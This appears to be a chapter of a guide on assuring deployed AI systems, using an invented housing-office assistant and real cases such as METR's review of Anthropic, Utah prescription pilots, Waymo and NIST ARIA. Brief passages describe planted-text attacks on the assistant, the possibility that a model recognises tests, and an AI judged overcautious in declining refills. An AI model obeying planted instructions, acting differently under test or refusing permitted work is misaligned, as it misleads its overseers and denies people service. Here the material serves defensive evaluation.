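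METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic's February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research. METR had extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This later criticism is more specific and more useful, because Anthropic can check it.

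Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access like that of employees. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can no longer veto publication, though it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

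Even when METR has a right to comment on redactions, readers have to rely on its judgement. Alongside the November review, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because the evidence could have helped other developers move faster.

### The UK roadmap and the White House accord

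The UK and US governments have chosen voluntary measures, and neither requires general audits of leading AI developers. The UK's science and technology ministry published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025. It wants a larger market of outside assessors, and sees uneven quality, a shortage of skills and poor access to information as obstacles. It planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and work on a skills framework, which could in time lead to professional certification or registration. It also planned an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. A deployer such as the housing office may eventually find it easier to identify a competent assessor, but the roadmap doesn't oblige the office's vendor to give that assessor access.

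On 29 September 2026, US President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The signatories left open the possibility that these steps could later become law.

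*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force in December. The accord had none before then. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire its external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

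The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. That could be an advantage if they help make the standards testable. But an auditor that helps write a standard and then checks the company against it is partly checking its own work.

Critics also complain that the accord calls for an independent auditor without defining independence. A company could satisfy that wording by hiring a firm that earns much of its income from the company or needs the company's permission to publish. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article about a "giant loophole" in the deal, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may do this work could bring the firm more customers. That is a reason to check the criticism, which anyone can do by looking for a definition in the accord, and to be cautious about any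 proposed definition that fits existing accredited firms.

### Who checks the assessors

When the organisation under assessment pays, the assessor may worry about losing the next contract. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also call for other ways of paying for audits, and for people who move between developers and auditors to wait before taking certain roles. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Government funding wouldn't always solve the problem, since the Home Office paid for the test of an algorithm it had bought.

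Assessors can also have non-financial ties to developers. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The promise not to veto publication, made a month after Gyges's criticism, addresses only part of it. If the ties bias METR in Anthropic's favour, its agreement that the risk was low is weaker evidence than it seems, but its finding that the report was inadequate is stronger evidence than it seems.

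Stricter independence would also make skilled assessors scarcer. Many people who can evaluate leading models have worked at the companies that build them or know people who work there, and a long waiting period would exclude some of the best. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations form consortia or hire subcontractors to cover the skills they lack. For the housing office, a statistician, a security tester and a housing lawyer from three organisations might be a better team than one large firm.

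Accreditation is supposed to help buyers who can't judge an assessor's skill for themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers, with endorsements for specialities. Above the auditors they would put a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. (The bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates already work to a common standard, but they certify management systems.)

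How well this would work depends on whether assessors have an agreed method. NPL followed international standards for testing biometric systems, and an accrediting body could check whether another laboratory had followed them too. There are no comparable standards for assessing misalignment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. Even a careful, accredited auditor could therefore use a poor method.

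Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence, because a field can't develop standards from judgements that nobody else can examine. Brundage and colleagues think publication can't replace auditors, since companies rightly keep some details confidential and many other details take expertise to interpret. Both arguments are good, and they conflict mainly over how much a company may withhold. Outsiders can still learn a lot about which methods work if companies may withhold only what would help attackers or reveal customers' data. But the most informative evidence may stay hidden if companies may also withhold whatever would help competitors, as Anthropic did in November.

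A narrow scope is easier to deal with, as long as the assessor states it. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging the risk of a whole system or company from a component tested in isolation. They want auditors to be free to choose their own measures and to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. A narrow test can still be good evidence for a narrow claim. NPL's figures show how the algorithm performed on clear photographs, but they are not evidence of how well officers review the matches.

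The housing office can adopt most of these remedies without waiting for a national scheme. Its board, rather than the team that wants to launch the assistant, could choose the assessor, pay a fixed fee whatever the result, and agree in advance to give the regulator the full findings. The board could also hide twenty known omissions among the files it hands over. If the assessor found only six, the board would have little reason to trust a favourable report on the rest of the files.

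## Evidence gathered after launch

Even a careful assessor's findings describe only the assistant that the housing office tested on last year's applications. Once officers use it every day, the office can learn things it could not have learned before launch.

Officers may open every file in the first month and hardly any by the sixth. Housing advisers may notice which phrases seem to raise an applicant's priority and put them in every letter. The mix of cases can also shift, as when a large landlord evicts hundreds of tenants. A family wrongly given low priority in March may not become homeless until the winter. With 40,000 applications a year, the office will also meet failures too rare to appear in a sample of 1,000. Amsterdam corrected its welfare model's bias on old cases and learned only from its live pilot that the model was still not fair on new ones.

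### What the records leave out

Complaints, appeals, incident reports and overrides (cases where an officer rejects the assistant's advice) are the easiest evidence to gather, because the office would keep these records anyway. They can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. They are much less useful for counting failures, because a failure is recorded only if someone notices and reports it.

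Suppose the assistant omits a decisive fact from 1% of its summaries, or 400 a year. Officers notice a quarter of these omissions and log 60% of those they notice, so the log contains 60. The next year the officers are busier and notice only a tenth, so the log contains 24. A manager might mistake this 60% drop for an improvement in the assistant, which still omits decisive facts at the same rate.

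Complaints have a different bias. Applicants who never see the summary can't complain that it left something out, and people with less help and less confidence are less likely to appeal. If the office wrongly refuses priority to 100 people born abroad and 100 born in the country, and 4% of the first group and 20% of the second appeal, it will receive 4 appeals from the first group and 20 from the second. It will then appear to make five times as many errors against people born in the country, although the number is the same for both groups.

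A random sample avoids this problem because it includes cases that nobody complained about. If officers spend about seven hours a week reading 20 full files, they will have checked 1,040 by the end of the year, roughly as many as in the test before launch. However, a sample this small can be slow to reveal a failure. If a model update raised the omission rate from 1% to 5%, there would be about a 36% chance of finding no omissions in the first week's 20 files, while the office received nearly 40 flawed summaries a week. The sample would include only about one example a year of a failure that affects one case in a thousand.

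The office therefore needs both the records, to find new kinds of failure quickly, and the sample, to estimate how common they are. It should also repeat the trial with deliberately wrong advice every few months, since a fall in overrides may mean that the advice has improved or that officers have stopped checking it.

### Staged release in Utah

An organisation can limit harm while it gathers this evidence by releasing a system in stages, with fewer human checks at each stage. Utah runs a programme that temporarily waives some state rules so that companies can try this. In October 2026 Nolla Health began using AI there to issue first prescriptions for acne treatments to adults. The AI can choose only among preapproved treatments for the skin, and the pilot excludes severe acne.

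ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. In the first, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily, up to the 500th patient. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

If physicians found no errors at all, the rule of three would give these upper bounds on the AI's error rate:

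| Patients so far, with no errors found | 95% upper bound if reviewers catch every error | If they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

(ASCO AI in Oncology describes the second stage as "covering 500 patients", which might mean 500 more. The total would then be 600 and the bound 0.5%.)

The first stage is a fairly weak test of whether the AI is ready to work alone. An AI that makes a mistake with 2% of patients would have about a 13% chance of getting through 100 patients without a mistake. The stage does protect those patients, because a physician can stop a bad prescription, and it screens out an AI that is wrong one time in ten.

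Physicians probably won't agree with every prescription. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier real cases. If the rate were exactly 96%, the chance of clinicians agreeing with 100 recommendations in a row would be less than 2%. Someone therefore has to decide which disagreements count as errors, preferably before reviewing them.

The reviewers also see the AI's choice before they make their own, which may make them more likely to agree with it. For a sample of patients, a physician could write a prescription before seeing the AI's choice, then compare the two. Neither method would detect a skin reaction that starts three weeks later, so the pilot also needs to follow up its patients.

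The weekly sample matters most if errors become more common later. But a sample as small as the housing office's will rarely include a mistake that affects only one prescription in a thousand.

### How often doctors agree with the AI

In another Utah pilot, which has run since January 2026 and produced more data, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months' results, based on reviews by the company's own physicians. When the AI recommended a renewal, the first reviewer agreed 91% of the time. If that reviewer wanted more information, a second one looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one reviewer found the renewal appropriate.

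The second agreement rate could not be lower than the first, because second reviewers saw only the cases that the first reviewers had not approved. If they had also checked the 91 approvals in every 100 cases and objected to 5% of them, both reviewers would have agreed with the AI in only about 86 of every 100 cases.

Some disagreement is normal. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, clinicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. Agreement between clinicians is a better standard than perfect agreement, but meeting it doesn't show that the renewals were safe, because the reviewers judged them on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, two physicians could both approve the renewal and both be wrong. In a letter about the pilot, the American College of Physicians similarly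 says that agreement rates alone do not establish safety, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

It is also unclear which patients the 97% agreement rate covers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a blog post relaying local reporting, says that Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600. Applying the rate to everyone who asks for a refill would require knowing what happened to the other 1,700 or so requests.

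Doctronic has reported no adverse events. If the company would have heard of every one, no reports in 600 renewals would put the adverse event rate below about 0.5%. If it would have heard of only one in ten, the upper bound would be about 5%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, says that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. It also says that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

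In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every refill. That is a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it provides little support for the later phases, which remove that check.

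The decision to advance an AI to the next phase should depend on a test it could fail. Utah asks companies to propose benchmarks for advancing and a procedure for going back a phase if performance falls, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*. In a third pilot, run by the mental health company Legion Health, physicians must agree with at least 98% of the first 250 renewals, which allows five disagreements, as PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports. This benchmark is quite demanding, since an AI with a true disagreement rate of 4% would pass only about 6% of the time. But an AI that passed with exactly five disagreements could still have a true disagreement rate as high as 4.6%. The calculation also counts a disagreement about a missing detail the same as one about a dangerous drug.

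### Harms too rare for a pilot

No pilot of this size can say much about deaths. The research organisation RAND worked out in 2016 how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as people. Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If the cars had no fatal crashes at all, they would need

3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

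to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a similar test for injuries would need only about 4 million miles.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven far enough for some of these comparisons. A 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through January 2025. Compared with human drivers on similar roads in the same places, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in crashes with other vehicles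 at junctions, where those with a reported injury were 96% less frequent (95% interval 87% to 99%).

The study could not show whether Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the national human rate, 56.7 million miles would produce about 0.6 deaths on average, and none about 54% of the time, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would be very weak evidence of a lower rate. The national rate is also a poor baseline for city taxis because it includes motorways and country roads, where Waymo did little or no driverless driving.

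The main dispute is over the choice of baseline. Waymo has to report even minor crashes to the federal government, while the human figures come from police reports, and people often don't call the police. The researchers therefore adjusted the human injury rate upwards, using a federal estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without the adjustment, the large reductions in this study would be smaller, but they would still be reductions. An 80% reduction, for example, would become about 71%.

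It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare Waymo with. The baseline includes drunk, tired and newly qualified drivers, and many older cars, so it is suitable for estimating what would happen if Waymo replaced ordinary driving. A city choosing between Waymo and sober, professional taxi drivers in new cars would need a different baseline, and the reduction would probably be smaller. The researchers also worked for Waymo, although the crash reports come from a public federal database that outsiders can analyse.

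The housing office can make a similar comparison without waiting for millions of cases. It could keep a random tenth of applications on the old procedure, with officers writing their own summaries, and check both groups in the same way. Both groups would come from similar applicants in the same months, so the office would avoid most disputes about whether the baseline is fair.

### When earlier evidence expires

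Waymo updated its software during those 56.7 million miles, so the crash record averages several versions. If the latest version were worse, the earlier versions' good results could hide the problem for months. The housing office faces the same risk whenever its vendor changes the model, and a large body of evidence can make people slower to notice that it no longer applies.

Changes that look like improvements also need new evidence. Doctronic's physicians judged that the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases in which it declined to renew a prescription, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might well benefit patients, but the agreement rates came from the more cautious version, and the cases it passed to a physician were probably harder than those it approved. The tuned version would need its own results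 on the cases that the cautious version passed to a physician.

Nolla's contract with the state, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), requires any amendment to the proposal, which contains the safety protocol, to be in writing and signed by every party. How useful this control is depends on whether the protocol is specific enough that adopting a new model version would count as amending it.

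The assurance case should state the conditions under which each result holds, and somebody should have the job of checking them. For the housing office, the list might look like this:

| What changes | How the office would notice | What it should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates or replaces the model | Notice required by contract, plus a weekly check on fixed files | The omission test, the group comparisons and the red-team exercise |
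| Someone edits the assistant's instructions | The office's own change log | The omission test, and any test the edit could affect |
| The assistant gains a tool, such as one that changes records | The same log | The red-team exercise and the penetration test |
| Officers open fewer files | Logs of which files they open | The trial with deliberately wrong advice |
| More applications arrive by hand or in another language | Monthly counts | The omission test, on a fresh sample of the new cases |

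Some of these conditions can be numerical thresholds. In the earlier example, the assistant failed on 1% of typed applications and 6% of handwritten ones. If h is the handwritten share, the overall failure rate is 1% + 5% × h, which reaches the 2% limit when h is 20%. Because both failure rates are only estimates, the office might set the trigger at a handwritten share of 10% and check the two rates again then, instead of waiting until the overall rate exceeds the limit.

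The weekly check is meant to detect unannounced changes. The office could keep 200 old files whose decisive facts officers have already listed, run them through the assistant every week and count the facts it omits. If it usually omits about two and one week omits eight, something has probably changed, even if the vendor's version name is the same. These files can't replace a fresh sample, especially if someone has used them to adjust the assistant's instructions.

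For a planned update, the office can ask the vendor to keep the old version running for a month or two while the new version processes live applications without showing officers its output. Reviewers can then compare the two versions' outputs, and no applicant is affected if the new one is worse.

Retesting everything after every edit would be expensive, and staff who expect months of tests may put off repairs that applicants need. It makes sense to match the test to the change. But the person who wants the change shouldn't be the only one to decide that it is minor, and the weekly sample can check that judgement afterwards.

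### Assurance cases that update automatically

Tracking all this by hand is tedious, and several researchers want software to do part of it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding about an AI developer can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose occasional deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture; reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident; and continuous automated monitoring of the fastest changes. Lee and colleagues would connect the claims in a safety case to live measurements, so that each new test updates the case. They would also store approved versions in a registry where oversight bodies could trace changes.

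*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, by Zhao, proposes a more detailed design. Each piece of evidence is a machine-readable record with six parts: the property, the measure, the result, a plain description, the context in which the result holds, and a link to the test logs with a digital fingerprint of the component tested. If a developer alters the component, its fingerprint no longer matches the old evidence. Larger claims depend on these records. In one example, a system counts as "truthful" only if its source data have passed a check and its search function finds the right documents more than 90% of the time. Before each release, a program checks the claims against a policy and blocks the release if any claim fails.

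This would help the housing office with its own instructions and software. If someone edited the instructions, the omission result would lapse at once, and the new version could not go live until somebody had tested it. However, the office can't fingerprint the vendor's model because it can't see the model's files. For the model, it would still depend on the version name, the contract and the weekly check.

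The rules for combining results can also be wrong. Zhao suggests that when two models vote, the lower of their scores is a conservative estimate of their combined robustness, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would give 0.6. But if the pair succeeds only when both models are right, and they fail on different cases, their combined robustness could be as low as 0.4. A program would apply the mistaken rule at every update, and the assurance case would still look up to date.

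Automatic updates also depend on accurate records. If the office fed its override log into such a case, the fall from 60 logged omissions to 24 would count as an improvement, although the only change was that officers had stopped looking. An automatic rule can safely withdraw a claim when a condition fails, since the worst outcome is an unnecessary test. But a person should find out why the numbers improved before strengthening a claim.

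## Putting the evidence together

Software can keep an assurance case up to date, but people have to write it and decide whether the evidence is good enough. The housing office now has several kinds of evidence, and its board wants to know whether to launch the assistant.

### The housing office's case

All the figures in this table are invented. The office has added a comparison group and a limit to its second claim. It has weakened the third and fourth to claims that tests can support.

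| Claim | Evidence | Invented result | Remaining doubt | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The summaries omit a decisive fact in at most 2% of cases | Two officers compare 1,000 random summaries with the full files | 9 failures; 95% interval 0.4% to 1.7% | Both officers may overlook the same kinds of fact | A fresh sample with a rate clearly above 2% |
| 2. The assistant misses qualifying applicants born abroad at most 5 percentage points more often than others | Officers check the advice on 400 qualifying applicants from each group | It misses 12% and 10%; 95% interval for the gap −2 to +6 points | The gap may exceed 5 points; nobody has compared other groups | A larger sample with a gap clearly above 5 points |
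| 3. An applicant who can only submit letters and forms is unlikely to change the advice | Five red-team campaigns on a copy of the assistant | No successes; likelihood ratio about 32, against a required 20 | The model may have recognised the tests | A letter that repeatedly raises an applicant's priority |
| 4. An outsider is unlikely to reach the records through the office's own systems | Two penetration testers working separately, then a retest | One serious weakness, now repaired; the testers found 4 of 5 planted weaknesses | Nobody has tested the vendor's machines | Anyone who gets into the database without permission |

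The results support claims 1 and 3 at the levels the office set beforehand. Claim 4 has some support, but testers who find four of five planted weaknesses could have a true detection rate from about 28% to nearly 100%.

Claim 2 is unproven. The gap between 12% and 10% could be due to chance, or the true gap could be 6 points. If the two rates stayed the same, the office would need about 840 qualifying applicants from each group to show that the gap is under 5 points. Good results on the other claims can't make up for this, because securing the database doesn't improve the advice applicants get.

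The board might launch the summaries and leave the advice switched off until the office has settled claim 2, but this would undermine the evidence for claim 3. The red team counted an attack as successful only when planted text raised the advised priority. If a letter had made the assistant leave out an applicant's unpaid rent, the team would have counted that attack as a failure, yet attacks of that kind are the ones that matter when the advice is switched off. The testers would have to repeat some of their campaigns with a new definition of success. The office should also compare omission rates between groups, since claim 1 covers only the overall rate.

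The case also has to cover the officers, who caught only a quarter of the deliberately wrong advice in the office's (invented) trial.

### A government tender system

Lee and colleagues built a case for a real pilot system as part of their CSIRO study. Two people normally review each bid for a government contract, and they or a third party settle any disagreements. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two reviewers. The model received the bid and the scoring rules, but its users deliberately did not train it on past decisions. If they had, it might have agreed with human reviewers just by imitating those decisions.

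Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the claim is that a person and the AI together are at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old process of using two people. Both kinds of pair scored 200 synthetic tenders. The average inconsistency was 2.8% for a person and the AI, and 3.0% for two people. Lee and colleagues had set a threshold of 5%, and concluded that the government could safely adopt the AI reviewer.

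Comparing the AI with people is a strength, because it shows what the AI would replace. But the claim covers safety, fairness and reliability, while the published figures measure only inconsistency. Suppliers also have a motive to plant instructions for the AI in their bids, yet the case lists no red-team exercise among its evidence. The housing office's case at least makes such a gap visible, because it gives each claim its own row.

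Consistency also can't reveal an error that both reviewers make. If the person and the AI both favour long, polished bids, they will agree and treat short bids unfairly. Two people could share that bias too, so the result would still be "no worse than before", but that wouldn't mean the process was fair.

The numbers are also hard to interpret. The 2.8% figure can't be the share of tenders on which the reviewers disagreed, because 2.8% of 200 is 5.6. It may be an average over several scores for each tender. If reviewers had disagreed on 6 of the 200 tenders, the 95% interval would run from about 1.1% to 6.4%, which includes the 5% threshold. Lee and colleagues report 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, which is possible if each tender produced many scores, but a reader would need to know how many.

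It is also unclear whether the 5% threshold limits the increase in inconsistency or the inconsistency rate itself. The study's general method applies it to the difference between the new process and the old one. In reporting the result, however, Lee and colleagues compare the new process's 2.8% rate directly with 5%, which is stricter. The system passes either way, but one that raised inconsistency from 3% to 7% would pass only on the first reading.

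In the trial, the reviewers in each pair worked independently. In use, the system is supposed to help the remaining human reviewer by providing its assessments and reasons. If that person reads the AI's assessment first, the two will probably agree more often. The inconsistency rate would fall, which would look like an improvement, even though the government would have lost its second independent opinion.

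### When tests share an assumption

Two tests can have the same problem as two reviewers. Suppose a person and a program each attack a copy of the housing assistant with planted text, and each misses a fault 10% of the time. Both rely on the copy behaving like the live assistant. There is a 5% chance that it doesn't, perhaps because the live system reads scanned letters differently, and in that case both miss the fault. The chance that one test misses it is

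0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%.

If the two tests are otherwise independent, the chance that both miss it is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10² ≈ 6%.

Someone who overlooked the shared assumption would multiply 14.5% by itself and get 2.1%, about a third of the right answer. A third test of the same kind would bring the chance down to 5.1%, and no number of further tests would bring it below 5%.

A weaker test can be more useful if it doesn't rely on the copy. The office could submit a few invented applications to the live assistant and withdraw them before anyone acts on them. Suppose this check misses 30% of faults, independently of the other tests. Together, this check and one test on the copy would have a 4.4% chance of missing the fault (0.30 × 14.5%), lower than any number of tests on the copy alone could achieve.

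In engineering, a multi-legged argument is a case that supports one claim with several separate lines of support, or legs. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England used one for the station's protection software. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, worked out how much a second leg adds to confidence in the claim. They treat each leg as a piece of evidence together with the assumptions under which it supports the claim.

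One of their examples is a protection system that has to work whenever a plant needs it. After 4,603 demands without a failure, engineers can be 99% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, if the test demands resemble real ones. If the engineers are only 99% sure of that assumption, their doubt about the claim could be as high as about 2%, instead of 1%. More tests of the same kind would reduce the doubt due to the limited number of demands, but not the 1% doubt about whether the demands were realistic.

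In another example, a single leg gives 81% confidence. The evidence leaves a 10% doubt even if the assumption is true, and the assumption has a 10% chance of being false. The value of adding a similar second leg depends on how often both assumptions are false together:

| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
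| 1% | 89.1% |

These figures are cautious because Bloomfield and Littlewood assume that two sound legs support the claim no more strongly than one. If two sound legs instead made the claim certain, which they call perhaps unrealistically optimistic, confidence would reach 97.2% when the legs' assumptions are independent.

Legs that use different kinds of evidence can add more confidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood combine the statistical leg with a mathematical proof that the software matches its specification. There is a 10% chance that the specification is wrong, so the proof alone gives 90% confidence. The two legs together give 98.1% if their assumptions are independent, but Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that such assumptions usually are. If engineers discovered that their test demands were unrealistic, they would have reason to suspect that they had also misunderstood the system's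 requirements and so written the wrong specification.

The housing office's claims 1 and 2 share an assumption of this sort. Officers judge which facts are decisive and which applicants qualify, so if they misunderstand the priority rules, both results could be wrong. A housing lawyer who independently read fifty of the files would test that assumption for both claims. The office can find other shared assumptions by listing what each result relies on and looking for repeated entries.

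It is much harder to quantify confidence in the combined evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* offers a newer method that treats claims differently according to how far they depend on one another, but someone still has to judge that dependence. Littlewood and Wright's *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* shows that adding a second leg, or line of argument, can reduce confidence even when all its results are favourable. This could happen if a long run of perfect scores made people suspect that the test couldn't detect failures.

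Independent checking has limits even in physics. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite research showing that, for more than a century, physicists overestimated the accuracy of their published measurements of constants such as the speed of light, despite having colleagues and rivals around the world to check them.

### Three kinds of test on the same applications

NIST's ARIA pilot provides a rare comparison of different kinds of test on the same systems. According to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning travel. Each kind of test worked differently:

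- In model testing, an engineer typically ran a short script of fixed prompts.
- In red-teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. For travel, they might try to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.
- In field testing, people used the application as they might in ordinary life, for example to plan a trip of their own.

Trained annotators then judged the conversations, and the red-teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST converted the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse, and published the results for three applications as examples.

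| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall (the highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television assistant | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, since they did different tasks. But one can compare, at least roughly, the results of the three kinds of test on a single application, and each application got its worst score on a different kind. Someone who ran only the scripted prompts would have thought the travel planner almost free of problems.

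The tests agreed on some things. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) report that annotators and users were generally more favourable than unfavourable, and that some faults recurred across the applications, including broken rules, unnatural dialogue and superfluous information.

The results differed most for the meal planner, which did badly on the script and fairly well with real users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, that the model may handle single scripted prompts poorly, or that the script may not resemble the way people plan meals.

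NIST's detailed scores help to choose among these explanations. Annotators answered the same five questions about conversations from every kind of test, and on those questions the meal planner averaged 6.3 in model testing, 3.4 in red-teaming and 2.8 in field testing. Since annotators also found far fewer problems in field testing than in model testing, most of the gap can't be due to users missing faults. The script or the model's handling of it is a more likely cause. Chance may also have contributed, because the script had only eight prompts, including one for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better".

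The typical field tester of the television assistant strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers, but gave it only a middling score for being helpful, complete and satisfying. The assistant may have avoided spoilers by withholding things that users wanted to know, and it would still have passed a test that measured only spoilers.

NIST used the highest of the three scores as the overall score. This prevents an average from hiding a bad result (the meal planner's average would have been 4.2), but it also means that eight prompts determined the meal planner's overall score. An assurance case doesn't need a single number, so whoever writes one can report the three results separately and investigate why they differ. For example, if the housing office's omission test went well but officers kept complaining about the summaries, the office should read those summaries before deciding which evidence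 to believe.

The pilot was small, and its questionnaire scores came from 19 field testers and 51 red-teamers. Greenberg and colleagues didn't use the scores to rank the models, partly because the method doesn't yet account for measurement uncertainty. Also, in 111 of 964 initial judgements, the annotator couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules.

### What the office can borrow from the developer

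The housing office doesn't have the resources to run every kind of test on everything, and the model's developer has probably run many already. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, recommend that supplier and customer write the assurance case together. They provide a template for the evidence and suggest contract terms that oblige the supplier to disclose it. A customer that has no relationship with the supplier must gather all the evidence itself. The Alan Turing Institute's summary of the same work, *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, acknowledges that suppliers may be reluctant to share everything relevant.

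What the office can borrow depends on whether the result would still apply to its own system and applicants.

| Subject | What the office can borrow | What it must test itself |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Known weaknesses, such as poor results on handwriting | Omissions from summaries of its own applications |
| Fairness | Languages or groups for which the model has done badly | Error rates among its own applicants |
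| Planted text | Attacks that worked, and comparisons between models | Attacks through its own forms, with its own instructions and tools |
| Security | A dated penetration test of the vendor's machines, with its scope | Its own accounts, database and connections |
| Human review | Research on how people use AI advice | Whether its own officers catch wrong advice |

A borrowed result should come with the model version, the interface, the number of test cases and the name of whoever ran the test. The office also needs to know how much the tester accepted without checking, and a stated assurance level would help to show this.

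A developer's report of a failure is usually safer to rely on than its report of a clean result. If the developer reports that a hidden instruction in a document steered the model, the office should assume that the same attack works on its assistant until its own tests suggest otherwise. Even if the developer reports that no such attack worked, the office has to test its assistant, because it has added its own instructions, documents and software.

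Developers often publish little evidence that a deployer could reuse in an assurance case. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the latest edition of a survey of AI agents, covers 30 widely used products. According to the AI Agent Index website, the developers of 25 of these disclose no results from their own safety tests, and 23 have no information about tests by outsiders. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, developers have published safety evaluations of the agent's own behaviour for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In the *2025 AI Agent Index*, 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%) have no public information.

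According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, many developers report on the underlying language model but disclose little or nothing about the safety of the agent they have built on it. Only five of the 30 agents have any published record of known security incidents or concerns, and two of those records describe weaknesses to planted instructions. A buyer shouldn't conclude that the other 25 agents are free of such weaknesses.

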